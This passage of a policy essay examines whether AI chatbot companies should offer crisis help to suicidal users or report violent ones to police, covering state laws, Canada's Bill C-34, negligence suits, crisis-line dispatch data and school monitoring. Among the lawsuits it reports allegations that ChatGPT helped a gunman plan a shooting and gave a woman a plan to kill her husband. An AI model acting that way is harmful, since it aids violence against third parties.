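Washington followed with a more detailed law in 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the protocol must include reasonable ways of identifying suicidal messages, a referral to crisis services, and measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging or describing self-harm. The referral may be automated, so staff don't have to read anything. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* calls Washington's law more prescriptive than California's or Oregon's. All three laws let individuals sue.

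MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve states with such laws, all of which require a suicide protocol. Georgia and Washington also cover self-harm related to eating disorders. Only Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the crisis rules to harm to others or imminent violence, so in the other ten states those rules don't require a company to have any plan for a user like Ben. According to Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers*, states usually prohibit companies from offering a companion chatbot without a suicide protocol.

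Legislators distinguish between suicide and violence mainly when they decide what a company must do about something a user has said. Their rules on what a chatbot may tell a user treat the two more alike. New Hampshire prohibits certain online services from encouraging a child to imminently engage in self-harm, suicide or a violent crime, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, according to a later California State Assembly analysis.

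Another California bill, the PAUSE Act, could change that too by requiring companies to act on statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the chatbot would have to display a warning, so the law would require at least some response to Ben.

Legislators have a practical reason to start with suicide. The United States has a national crisis line for people who may kill themselves, so a referral is easy for a law to specify and for companies to provide. The country has no equally well-known number for people about to attack somebody.

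### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and put duties on large chatbot services as well as social media.

Section 51 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would treat Ana and Ben the same way within the chat. It applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must immediately break off and direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is open at that moment and where the user can deal with a human being. This is stricter than the American laws, under which a phone number may be enough even if nobody answers.

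The bill also treats the two dangers differently when it comes to notifying the police. It would require the Commission to publish guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP of content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury to "another individual", but it requires no such guidelines for users who may kill themselves.

Companies would also have to tell the Commission how many times they had notified police of such risks, which forces, and in what circumstances. The public version of these reports would leave out the circumstances. The reports would fill part of the gap in OpenAI's own figures, which OpenAI does not break down by country.

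The bill does not require companies to call the police. Its guidelines would set out when companies "should" do so, and companies must disclose their criteria for police reports, "if any". A company that never reported anyone could apparently say so and still comply. But section 52 lets the government impose further measures for crises by regulation, and its wording may be broad enough to include compulsory reports to police, even about suicide. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticizes the government for leaving dozens of important questions to future regulations, and compulsory police reporting could become one of them.

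The Government of Canada's public summary, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, mentions the crisis measures but not the police guidelines. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, which is campaigning against the bill, pays more attention to the guidelines in an Epoch Times article on the bill's chatbot rules. He warns that vague duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to monitor more and to report harmless people to police when in doubt.

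Neilson is right that a chatbot can't interrupt suicidal messages without software that checks for them. Under the bill, companies need not search for "harmful content", which it defines by seven categories, such as incitement to violence. Ben's threat might fit one of them, but Ana's message fits none, so the exemption may not limit the duty to notice her. Checking messages with software is less intrusive than it sounds, because the chatbot already has to process every message to answer it. Users lose more privacy when staff read the conversation or police receive it.

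He also suggests that the "crisis intervention services" in section 51 could include the RCMP. That seems unlikely, because the section requires the chatbot to direct the user towards a service, which is different from sending officers to the user's home. His worry about excessive reporting is more plausible if the Commission sets a low threshold in its guidelines. "Reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" is a much weaker condition than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk", and a cautious company might treat an official recommendation as an order.

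The bill was still in committee on 5 December, when MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Most of the argument has been about banning under-16s from social media accounts and about the definition of hate, and the police guidelines may get less scrutiny.

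The table compares the main rules. A company may of course do more than the law requires.

| Law | Danger to the user | Danger to others | Notice to police |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law on child sexual abuse material | No general rule | Sexual exploitation of children only | Compulsory, through the national clearinghouse |
| US emergency disclosure | Covered | Covered | Permitted for both |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Outside it where suicide is no crime | Suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | Compulsory for hosting services |
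| California SB 243 | Compulsory crisis referral | No rule | No rule |
| New York companion law | Compulsory detection and crisis referral | No rule | No rule |
| Connecticut and Rhode Island | Compulsory crisis protocol | Crisis protocol extends to harm to others or imminent violence | No duty described |
| Canada's Bill C-34 (not yet law) | Compulsory interruption and crisis referral | The same | Guidelines for danger to others only |

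OpenAI's practice of offering help to suicidal users and reserving police referrals for violent ones therefore has close parallels in legislation. Legislators may have copied what companies already did, or both may have chosen the most readily available responses. The parallel shows that the distinction is conventional, which is some evidence that it's workable but weaker evidence that it's right.

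### Could a court hold a company liable for its silence?

Courts, as well as legislatures, can create legal duties. California judges created the therapist's duty to protect in the Tarasoff case, and the legislature later wrote it into statute. A court could create a similar duty for AI companies under negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

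Lior favours a narrow version of that duty. The argument for it rests on four premises:

1. The company has a special relationship with the user, so it is an exception to the rule that people need not protect strangers from one another.
2. The company actually knew of the danger, because software flagged the conversation and a person read it.
3. The company could foresee who might be hurt.
4. The company could have taken a reasonable step, such as telling the police.

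Even then, the family would have to prove that the step would probably have prevented the harm. That would be difficult for the Tumbler Ridge families, because the police had already visited the attacker's home and taken guns.

The special relationship is probably the weakest premise. Lior points out that AI companies owe their users much less confidentiality than therapists owe their patients, so a duty to report would conflict less with the companies' other obligations. But this doesn't establish a special relationship. If anything, the lack of professional obligations makes OpenAI's relationship with a user more like a shop's with a customer than a doctor's with a patient. The *Nally* ruling in favour of the church counsellors also weighs against a special relationship.

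In one of the British Columbia claims, the parents of two girls caught up in the Tumbler Ridge shooting try to close this gap by alleging that ChatGPT was acting as the attacker's "pseudo-therapist" (Thiele, 2026, *Generative AI not immune from potential legal action*). That could help them if the chat logs support it. But the company's duty would then depend on how each person used the chatbot, and someone who asked only about guns would have no therapist-like relationship with it.

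Courts also sometimes hold that a person who voluntarily takes on the job of protecting others must do it with reasonable care. OpenAI reads flagged conversations and says it notifies police of imminent threats, so a family might argue that it had taken on such a job. The drawback is that, if courts agreed, a company could reduce its legal risk by promising less.

Actual knowledge is easier to show, at least in some cases. *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (Lior, 2026) proposes a duty that begins only after an AI system has flagged a user's behaviour and humans have reviewed it. The events before Tumbler Ridge meet this condition, because OpenAI admits that its staff read the flagged messages, but the Florida State shooting does not on the facts known so far.

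In the Gavalas case, Google's duty could depend on whether a person had reviewed the account. Lior treats Google's alleged 38 flags as ample warning and thinks they could support a claim. Under her own narrower formula, though, Google would have had no duty unless somebody had read the account. A court following that formula would have to reject the claim in one of her best examples if nobody had. Relying on flags alone would create a much wider duty, since software may flag an enormous number of harmless people.

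A foreseeable victim is hard to identify when a user writes about violence in general. The victim in *Tarasoff* was easy to identify, but Lior notes that violent language in many chatbot conversations has no clear target, and courts would have to decide how specific a threat must be. They already disagree about this for therapists, as the different rules in Arizona and Nebraska show.

If a phone call counts as a reasonable step, a company could have taken one in nearly every case. But a court should also weigh the effects of calls about harmless users, because a company must decide before it knows which user is dangerous. Lior accepts that mistaken reports could be numerous and could have real consequences for the people reported, which is one of her reasons for keeping the duty narrow.

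For self-harm, she suggests that a company might have to warn authorities or designated relatives, depending on the user's age and circumstances. She also raises the possibility of having adults name an emergency contact when they use a chatbot. Less than three weeks after she published that suggestion in April 2026, OpenAI introduced its Trusted Contact feature, which is optional. If courts adopted her idea, they would have to decide what a company owes to adults who name nobody, who may need help the most.

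Her proposal would also require more of chatbot companies than California requires of therapists, who have no duty to tell a suicidal patient's family. It would be strange if a company had to warn Ana's sister when Ana's psychiatrist did not, but Ana's prior consent makes this much less strange. The proposal is therefore strongest for people who have named a contact.

### What the lawsuits have decided so far

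In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the Florida State shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. Either argument could defeat a claim that OpenAI failed to warn anyone. If the court accepted only the first, the Tumbler Ridge families could argue that their case is different because OpenAI's staff had read the attacker's messages. A ruling that AI companies have no duty to warn would hurt their case much more, though a Florida decision wouldn't bind courts in California or Canada.

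OpenAI has also raised a free speech defense. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the response of a woman whose husband died in the shooting at Florida State. She says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, to shield its conduct.

A federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, considered the same defence in a suit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself. In May 2025 she let most of the case continue and said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties later settled, so no appeal court has reviewed her decision.

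The free-speech defence mainly concerns what a chatbot tells a user, and has much less to do with whether employees who read a threat should have called the police. Most of the suits object to what the chatbot said at least as much as to the company's failure to report. Gavalas's father, for instance, argues that Gemini was a defective product. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a newer suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions and gave her a "personalized plan" for killing her husband. A company could lose such a case without any court deciding when companies must report users.

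The British Columbia claim that Thiele describes addresses the reporting decision more directly. The parents allege that OpenAI's software flagged the attacker's conversations to a human moderator and other employees, and that those employees believed there was an "imminent risk of serious harm to others" and that OpenAI should tell the police. If the parents can prove this, they will have shown that some of OpenAI's staff thought the case met the kind of standard the company now publishes. O'Leary's letter gives the opposite account of what the review found.

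The parents also say that OpenAI knew of "long-range planning". This is hard to reconcile with an imminent risk, since the attack came eight months after the ban. That gap may make the company's failure look worse, because it had plenty of time to act, but it also supports OpenAI's claim that nothing seemed imminent in June.

The rulings reported so far have not settled whether AI companies have a duty to report users. The December order to release the Tumbler Ridge logs concerns public access to them. In Florida's consumer-protection suit against OpenAI and Altman, a federal judge decided only that the case belonged in state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

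Thiele, a Canadian lawyer, wants companies to act without waiting for the courts. He would encourage them to notify police immediately about a user's "potential violent tendencies", and to give emotionally vulnerable users information and phone numbers for mental health support. He keeps the usual distinction between threats to others and self-harm, but sets a very low threshold for notifying police. "Potential violent tendencies" could describe many angry people, and a court would do better to adopt Lior's narrower trigger.

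### Would a duty to report make companies stop looking?

If a company becomes liable once its staff have read a threat, it can limit its liability by having them review fewer conversations. Lior warns that a duty could lead companies to cut back their monitoring for this reason. The risk is greatest under the narrow duty she recommends, because a company would not be liable for conversations that nobody reviewed.

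If a company's duty depends on human review, it could reduce its liability by reviewing fewer conversations, even though this would make the public less safe. Suppose OpenAI's reviewers read a thousand flagged conversations a week and correctly report two dangerous users. If they read only five hundred, they might miss one of those users, but the company would not be liable because nobody had read that user's messages. It would still be liable for any dangerous user the reviewers wrongly ignored among the five hundred they read.

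Reports of child sexual abuse material suggest that companies differ greatly in how much they find when the law doesn't require them to search. In 2023 Apple made 267 reports to the national clearinghouse, while Facebook made nearly 18 million. Apple runs no comparable social network and encrypts much of what its customers store, so willingness to search doesn't fully explain the gap. But a duty to report has little effect on a company that finds almost nothing. Facebook's figure also shows that a company can have a duty to report and still search, though images of abuse are easier to recognize than a credible threat.

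Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance because it is now clear that users can come to serious harm. That would help against a company that switched off its software the day after a ruling, but less against one that quietly raised the score at which the software sends a conversation to a reviewer. The second company could say, perhaps truthfully, that it made the change to protect privacy.

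A legislature could address the problem by requiring companies to monitor users' messages. New York already requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal messages. An American law that required companies both to monitor for threats to others and to report them to police would face constitutional problems.

### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government. It generally doesn't restrict a private company that checks messages for its own reasons and then decides to tell the police. But it can apply to a company that acts as the government's agent, which happens most obviously when a law forces the company to search. Lior mentions this danger as a reason to avoid an overly broad duty.

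Strong government encouragement may be enough to make a private company's search count as a government search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the US Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed, but didn't require, railways to test certain workers for drugs and alcohol. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to these optional tests, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them and made plain that it wanted the results. It then upheld the tests as reasonable, so a government search can still be legal.

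Congress avoided much of this difficulty with child sexual abuse material by requiring companies to report what they know about while stating that they need not search for it. Courts have generally treated a company's voluntary scanning as a private search. The same design would suit a duty to report threats, but companies would be free to stop looking for them. If a legislature compelled companies to search, it would strengthen the argument that they were working for the state.

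OpenAI gave the FBI Darren Zhou's messages about killing his ex-girlfriend. If a statute had forced OpenAI to scan his conversations and report what it found, his lawyer could have argued that the government had searched them without a warrant. If a judge had agreed, prosecutors might have been unable to use the messages or some of the evidence detectives found because of them. Prosecutors could reply that users give up some privacy when they share their messages with a company, but courts have not settled how far that reasoning applies to chatbots.

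Having staff read a conversation before reporting it catches some of the software's mistakes and may also give police a firmer case. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that an investigator should have obtained a warrant before opening email attachments that Google's software had flagged but nobody at Google had viewed. Other appeals courts have been more permissive.

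State suicide protocols are less of a problem because the result of the compelled search stays in the chat. New York requires a company to detect Ana's suicidal message and show her a crisis line, but the state learns nothing about her. In Rhode Island and Connecticut, however, if a company detects a violent threat because the law requires a protocol, and then chooses to call the police, a defence lawyer could cite *Skinner* and argue that it was never really a private search.

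Courts usually penalize an illegal search by excluding the evidence from a criminal trial. That penalty also matters more for Ben than for Ana, because prosecutors may need his messages to convict him. Ana has committed no crime, so there would be no trial, and the rule would do little to deter the state from having a company search her conversations and sending an officer to her door.

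## What happened when other services called for help more readily?

Social networks and crisis lines send police or paramedics to suicidal people every day, and monitoring software in American schools can lead to the same kind of visit. OpenAI, by contrast, has chosen not to refer self-harm cases. It is hard to tell whether the other services save more lives by calling for help, because most of them publish how often they call but not what happened afterwards.

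### Facebook and other social networks

In 2017 Facebook began using software to find posts and live videos in which someone might be thinking of suicide. Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reported that this had led to more than 100 welfare checks in the previous month.

According to Facebook (2018), a trained employee reviews each case, whether the software or a worried friend raised it. If the person seems at risk, Facebook shows them helpline numbers and suggests reaching out to a friend. If self-harm may be imminent, it may contact local authorities. OpenAI follows roughly these steps for Ben, who threatens a colleague, but Facebook follows them for people like Ana, who is saving pills.

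By November 2018 Facebook's suicide-risk software was producing about ten reports a day to emergency responders, or 3,500 in a year, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). These figures exclude cases raised by other users. They also exclude Europe, where Facebook had not introduced the system because data protection law restricts the collection of health details.

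The numbers have since grown. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) that it alerted emergency services to more than 19,000 possible suicides in the previous year. That is about 52 a day, compared with about two referrals a day by OpenAI. Under OpenAI's stated policy, none of its referrals should concern self-harm alone. The increase since 2018 is probably smaller than it looks, because the newer figure covers Instagram and doesn't exclude cases that users reported.

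Meta is now building the same thing for its chatbot, for adults as well as teenagers. When it is ready, the police might visit Ana if she confides in Meta AI, but not if she writes the same words to ChatGPT.

Meta's *Suicide prevention* page says that these alerts "have saved lives", without giving a figure. The claim is very likely true. If one visit in a thousand interrupted an attempt that would have been fatal, 19,000 visits would save 19 people. The other 18,981 visits would go to people who would have survived anyway, some grateful for the help and some terrified. Meta could narrow the estimate by publishing how often responders found the person, how often that person was in danger and how often they took someone to hospital.

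Outsiders have had little evidence about how well the programme worked. A New York Times review of four police reports, summarized by the health care research firm Advisory Board (2019), suggested that it didn't always work as intended, but four reports are too few to show how often it failed. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance*, a critical account of such systems, describes a case in Mumbai in which police reportedly went to a young man's home. Indian law gave them the power to authorize psychiatric intervention against his will.

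Meta also reports threats against other people. Under its *Violence and Incitement* policy, it works with police when it believes there is "a genuine risk of physical harm" or a direct threat to public safety. It considers the context, and treats a wish that terrorists would die as not credible unless it has specific evidence to the contrary. The policy does not require the danger to be imminent, so on paper Meta may report a threat earlier than OpenAI would. Meta gives a yearly count of suicide referrals, but the policy includes no such count for violence.

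Snap, the company behind Snapchat, publishes many more figures. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), in the second half of 2025 Snap took action about 198,000 times over threats and violence and 54,000 times over self-harm and suicide. It shared suicide resources 38,503 times. Its safety teams can notify emergency services, but the report doesn't give the number of times they did, which would be the most useful figure.

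Snap's figures show that reviewers have to get through a lot of harmless material. Users made almost 1.1 million reports of threats or violence, and Snap took action about once for every seven. Some of the other reports will have been duplicates, but many were presumably about jokes or quarrels, or made by mistake.

Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, said in an early edition of its *Transparency Report* that it worked with police "in cases of immediate danger and/or self-harm", a phrase that covers both dangers. None of these three companies has a rule like OpenAI's that keeps emergency services out of suicide cases.

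### When crisis lines act without consent

The 988 Lifeline, to which ChatGPT refers American users, will send police or paramedics to a caller who doesn't want them. Under 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), counsellors must ask everyone about suicide. If someone is at imminent risk, the counsellor looks for the least invasive way to keep them safe, such as a plan they both agree on. Calling emergency services against the person's wishes is a last resort, but counsellors must do it if nothing less invasive will keep the person safe.

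A supplemental guide to the *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) defines imminent risk as a belief that the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future if nobody acts. After every dispatch, a supervisor and the staff involved review whether a gentler response would have worked. OpenAI has not described a comparable review of its police referrals.

The network adopted firmer rules after counsellors had called for help too rarely. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) recounts a study in which researchers listened in on calls in 2003 and 2004 and heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services to six of the callers, eight callers changed their minds, and in ten cases the counsellor took no rescue action.

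Today about 2% of 988 calls lead to a dispatch. Drapeau, who works for the nonprofit that runs the network, found 38,759 dispatches in nearly two million calls to one group of centres between late 2019 and 2023. The share may vary widely between centres. In a 2007 sample of four, it ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Some centres may have had more callers in danger, but a caller's chance of meeting a police officer may also have depended on who answered.

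988 Lifeline says that more than half of its dispatches happen with the caller's consent. Drapeau's figures support this only if people responders couldn't find are excluded. Across both groups of centres he studied, callers had consented in 53% of the remaining cases. When the people who weren't found are included, the share known to have consented falls to 46%.

Critics think 988 understates how often it calls the police. *The Problem With 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024), a report partly funded by the peer support line Trans Lifeline, cites state data in which an average of 3.6% of crisis calls led to a police dispatch. The highest state rate was 17.3%. But the data include lines outside the 988 network, and a few states pulled up the average, since the median state reported 2.0%.

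Their complaint about secrecy is stronger. They sent two freedom of information requests to the federal agency that oversees 988. Two years after the first request, they received a partial reply that contained nothing about emergency interventions. CBS News later reported on figures for involuntary rescues, but the figures didn't show how many relied on police rather than paramedics.

Crisis Text Line, a separate American service, asks texters in turn whether they have thought of suicide, have a plan, have the means and intend to act within 24 to 48 hours. According to Crisis Text Line's *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023), 3% of conversations involved imminent risk, and counsellors calmed 69% of those texters during the conversation. The line requested emergency services for the others. Crisis Text Line (2020) put these requests at 0.82% of conversations, or about 28 a day.

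An Irish text line for young people called for help at a similar rate. *250,000 Conversations* (spunout, 2026) counts 2,922 emergency interventions over five years, or 1.2% of conversations.

These percentages can't be applied to ChatGPT, because people who contact a crisis line are already in trouble. One percent of ChatGPT's weekly users would be around ten million people. AI companies can learn more from the finding that a conversation can often reduce the danger before anyone has to call the police. However, a texter who seems calmer at the end of a chat may still attempt suicide the following week.

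### The lines that refuse

Some organizations that help suicidal people won't send emergency help without permission. Samaritans, the line ChatGPT refers people to in Britain, lets callers make their own decisions and calls an ambulance only if someone seems incapable of making rational ones. Trans Lifeline's *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* explains a similar rule. Samaritans NYC doesn't trace calls or take any action without the caller's consent.

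| Line | A suicidal caller who refuses help | A caller who threatens someone else |
|---|---|---|
| 988 Lifeline | Must send responders at imminent risk, as a last resort | Same standard, though the detailed policy covers only suicide |
| Crisis Text Line | Calls 911 if the texter may act soon and can't agree on a safety plan | Asks the same questions and may call 911 |
| Samaritans | No call unless the person seems incapable of rational decisions | Contacts emergency services, with or without consent, if it can identify those involved |
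| Trans Lifeline | No call | Calls the authorities about a credible threat |
| Samaritans NYC | No call | No exception described |

OpenAI's rule seems much less unusual when compared with those of Samaritans and Trans Lifeline. To protect a third party, both will override a caller's wishes. They won't do so to protect the caller, apart from the narrow exception for callers who lack rational capacity. This pattern is common enough that Stand with Trans' *Trans Lifeline Library*, a guide to support lines, has a symbol for services that generally need the caller's permission to call for help but make exceptions for the safety of others or of minors.

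Trans Lifeline argues that an unwanted rescue can increase a suicidal person's risk of suicide by making their life worse. Police may mistreat the caller, a hospital may send a bill the caller can't pay, and a young person's family may learn that their child is transgender and throw them out. It also says that callers talk honestly only after hearing that nobody will call the authorities. It reports better results from this approach but gives no numbers. The argument is strongest for its own callers, who have particular reasons to fear police and hospitals.

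988 Lifeline (2024) replies that most suicidal people remain ambivalent about dying, and that callers to a suicide prevention service are probably among them. That is a good reason to try to keep the caller alive but a weaker reason to send police, and 988 itself acknowledges the "questionable efficacy" of a law enforcement response. The argument is also weaker for Ana, who opened a general-purpose chatbot and may not have been looking for rescue, although mentioning the pills at all suggests that part of her wants an answer.

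Sending mental health workers avoids some of this dispute. NRI (2025), a research institute on public mental health services, describes one American state where the crisis line resolved 78% of contacts itself and 21% needed a mobile crisis team. The teams resolved 72% of their cases without more intensive care. But an AI company with users everywhere can't assume each of them has such a team nearby.

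Crisis lines provide much less evidence about violence than about suicide. According to *Everybody Hurts 2020* (2020), a Crisis Text Line report, texters mentioned thoughts of killing someone else only two or three times a week, most often in a school shooting or the murder of a partner. They mentioned suicidal thoughts in 28% of conversations, which works out to more than 6,000 a week. The line's counsellors ask about a plan, a method and a time in both kinds of case, so one procedure for both is workable. But the line receives too few threats to others to show whether that procedure predicts violence.

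### School monitoring

American schools have gone furthest in monitoring for both self-harm and threats to others. Gaggle, whose software scans what students write on school accounts, covers about six million students in roughly 1,500 districts, according to The Hechinger Report. More than 7,000 schools or districts have used its competitor GoGuardian. Alerts go to school staff, and what happens next depends on the school and on state law. Since 2023, Tennessee has required schools to report any threat of mass violence to police immediately.

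In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl's classmates teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked about killing all Mexicans. Gaggle, her school's monitoring software, flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents, officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at a different school and a psychological evaluation. Lurye (2025) reports in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that Gaggle's chief executive said the school had misused the software, which is meant to find early warning signs before a problem becomes a police matter.

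Lurye describes a similar case in which a girl joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. The company acted quickly, as critics wanted OpenAI to do before Tumbler Ridge, but a person who read the joke in context might well have ignored it.

Most alerts never reach the police. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle's software raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be no concern, including more than 200 set off by homework. One student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The companies generally don't publish their false alarm rates, and Lawrence is unusual mainly because reporters could obtain its data.

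Self-harm alerts can also lead to state intervention. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and these led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts. Adults may have found 72 children in serious danger, or they may have sent some children to hospital who needed only a long talk with a counsellor. The county's figures don't include the doctors' conclusions.

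School officials in Lawrence say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and educators elsewhere say it has saved lives. They may be right, but they chose the software, and nobody can observe what the same students would have done without an alert. It would also be wrong to treat the Tennessee arrest as typical.

Monitoring also creates a store of students' most private writing. The Independent reported that when journalists asked a district in Washington State for records, it accidentally gave them links that opened screenshots without a password. An AI company that sends more conversations to human reviewers has to protect the same kind of material.

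### What a mistaken report costs

For someone in Ana's position, the mildest harm is the shock of finding strangers at the door. She may have had no warning. Trans Lifeline's *Crisis Hotlines & Transgender Callers* (2023) says that most crisis lines forbid staff from telling callers that responders are on their way. If she doesn't open the door, police may break it down and leave her to pay for the repair.

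Callers interviewed by Leigh and colleagues described police violence, forced medication, and physical and sexual assault after a crisis line called for help. Some said they lost a job because of the intervention or that it strengthened their suicidal thoughts. Trans Lifeline cites the death of Kayden Clarke, a suicidal transgender man whom police killed. 988 Lifeline itself accepts that contact with emergency services can be "traumatic and dangerous" for some people.

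This evidence is anecdotal. Leigh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and surveyed 210, who were not a representative sample of callers, and used their report to campaign against rescues without consent. The evidence shows that serious harm happens, but Meta and 988 don't include injuries or deaths in the counts they publish, so nobody can work out from those counts how often it happens. The rate matters a great deal, because one death in ten thousand visits might be justified if the visits saved fifty people but would be indefensible if they saved none.

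Being taken to hospital by force can be harmful even when nobody is injured. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. He has probably heard mostly from families for whom it went badly, and others may remember it as frightening but lifesaving.

Ben faces different risks. A mistaken report about suicide may end when the officers leave, because it usually concerns someone who has committed no crime, but a mistaken report about violence can lead to an arrest, a criminal charge and a record, as the Tennessee girl found over a joke and the Brazilian farmer may have found over his conversations with ChatGPT. The visit may also be more dangerous, because officers who have been told about a gun and a planned murder will probably arrive ready to use force.

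### Do people say less when they expect a report?

Fear of being reported is widespread. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that the 988 crisis line would send police, 40% about being forced to go to hospital and 23% about ending up in jail. The poll measured worry rather than behaviour, so some of those people would presumably call anyway.

When Leigh and colleagues asked more directly about disclosure, 63% of people who had used a crisis line said they would not be comfortable sharing how suicidal or distressed they were if they knew the line could track their location. Of the whole sample, 36% said they were unlikely to call a line in future, and 88% of that group gave contact with police or other responders as a reason.

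Those figures almost certainly exaggerate the effect on the general public. About half of the respondents were transgender, and the survey asked people to predict their own behaviour after mentioning tracking. Still, some people had already changed their behaviour. One interviewee had switched to a phone number that hid her identity after police came to her home by mistake, and another used to hang up when counsellors asked where she was.

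A 2015 Trans Lifeline survey on suicide hotlines suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. Of the roughly 800 transgender Americans surveyed, around 70% had never called one, and more than half of those said they felt unsafe doing so in a crisis. About a quarter of respondents had dealt with police or emergency staff because of a crisis call. If that means a quarter of everyone surveyed, about five in six of the people who had ever called a hotline must have had responders sent to them, which is hard to believe. The figure may refer only to callers, or include calls somebody else made.

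People still disclose a great deal to services that may send the police. The 988 Lifeline received more than ten million calls, texts and chats in its first two years, and Crisis Text Line hears about suicide every few minutes. The possibility of a rescue therefore doesn't silence everyone, but many callers don't know about it, so their willingness to call doesn't show that they accept the risk. Leigh and colleagues complain that 988 says little about involuntary rescues in its advertising and puts the details far down its website.

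A reporting policy may therefore deter few people at first and more as arrests and unwanted visits make the news. It may also affect Ana and Ben differently. Ana could stop mentioning the pills to avoid the risk of a visit, but she would then lose the helpline and the advice. If Ben stops mentioning the gun, the company loses its chance to warn the police, but he may also lose a place where he was rehearsing the attack.

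None of these surveys compared what people said before and after a service changed its rules. Edwards's research on therapists came closer, but its results were too uncertain to settle the question. Meta could soon produce better evidence if it introduces calls to emergency services the way it introduced its alerts to parents, in four countries before the rest of the world. It could then compare how often people talk about suicide with its chatbot in countries with and without the calls.

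## How well can danger be predicted from what someone writes?

Software and trained readers can recognize a threat or a suicidal statement fairly well. Predicting which of the people who write them will act is much harder, because so few do. This rarity limits the prediction of violence much more than the prediction of suicide.

### A thousand attackers among a billion users

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and 1,000 of them will attempt serious violence in the coming year. The company's software flags 95% of those 1,000 people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The billion is roughly what OpenAI claims for ChatGPT, and the other numbers are invented.

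The software correctly flags 950 attackers. It is also right about 99.9% of the nearly one billion harmless users, but the 0.1% it wrongly flags amount to about a million people. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really would have done the harm, is therefore only about 0.1%, or one in a thousand.

If human reviewers then read every flagged conversation and keep 90% of the true cases and only 1% of the false ones, 855 attackers remain among about 10,900 people. The positive predictive value rises to roughly 8%. If the company reports all of these people, police will visit nearly twelve harmless people for every attacker, and the company will still have missed 145 attackers.

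The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. The odds that a random user is an attacker are one to a million. An attacker is 950 times as likely as a harmless user to trigger a flag (95% divided by 0.1%), so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 1,050. A reviewer is 90 times as likely to keep a flagged attacker's case as a flagged harmless user's (90% divided by 1%), so a decision to keep the case raises the odds to about 1 to 12.

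Further evidence can raise the odds again if it adds new information. That may be why the parental alerts that the Youth AI Safety Institute tested seemed to depend on an account's history.

The reviewers in the example are probably more accurate than real reviewers would be. The harmless conversations that reach them look like threats, and whatever misled the software may mislead a person too. If reviewers passed on 5% of these conversations instead of 1%, they would report about 50,000 harmless people, and the positive predictive value would fall below 2%.

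A footnote in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the same point with a medical comparison. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The violence in the invented example is a hundred times rarer than that disease.

### Suicidal users are far more common

In the same October 2025 post, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million people a week. The post gives no matching figure for violence. The best comparison so far comes from Crisis Text Line, whose texters mentioned suicidal thoughts about 2,000 times as often as thoughts of killing someone else. However, people who contact a crisis line aren't typical of ChatGPT's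 users.

OpenAI warns that its estimate could change significantly as its methods improve. The estimate is itself vulnerable to false positives. If the software that produced it wrongly flagged just 0.05% of users, a third of the people it counted would have been included by mistake.

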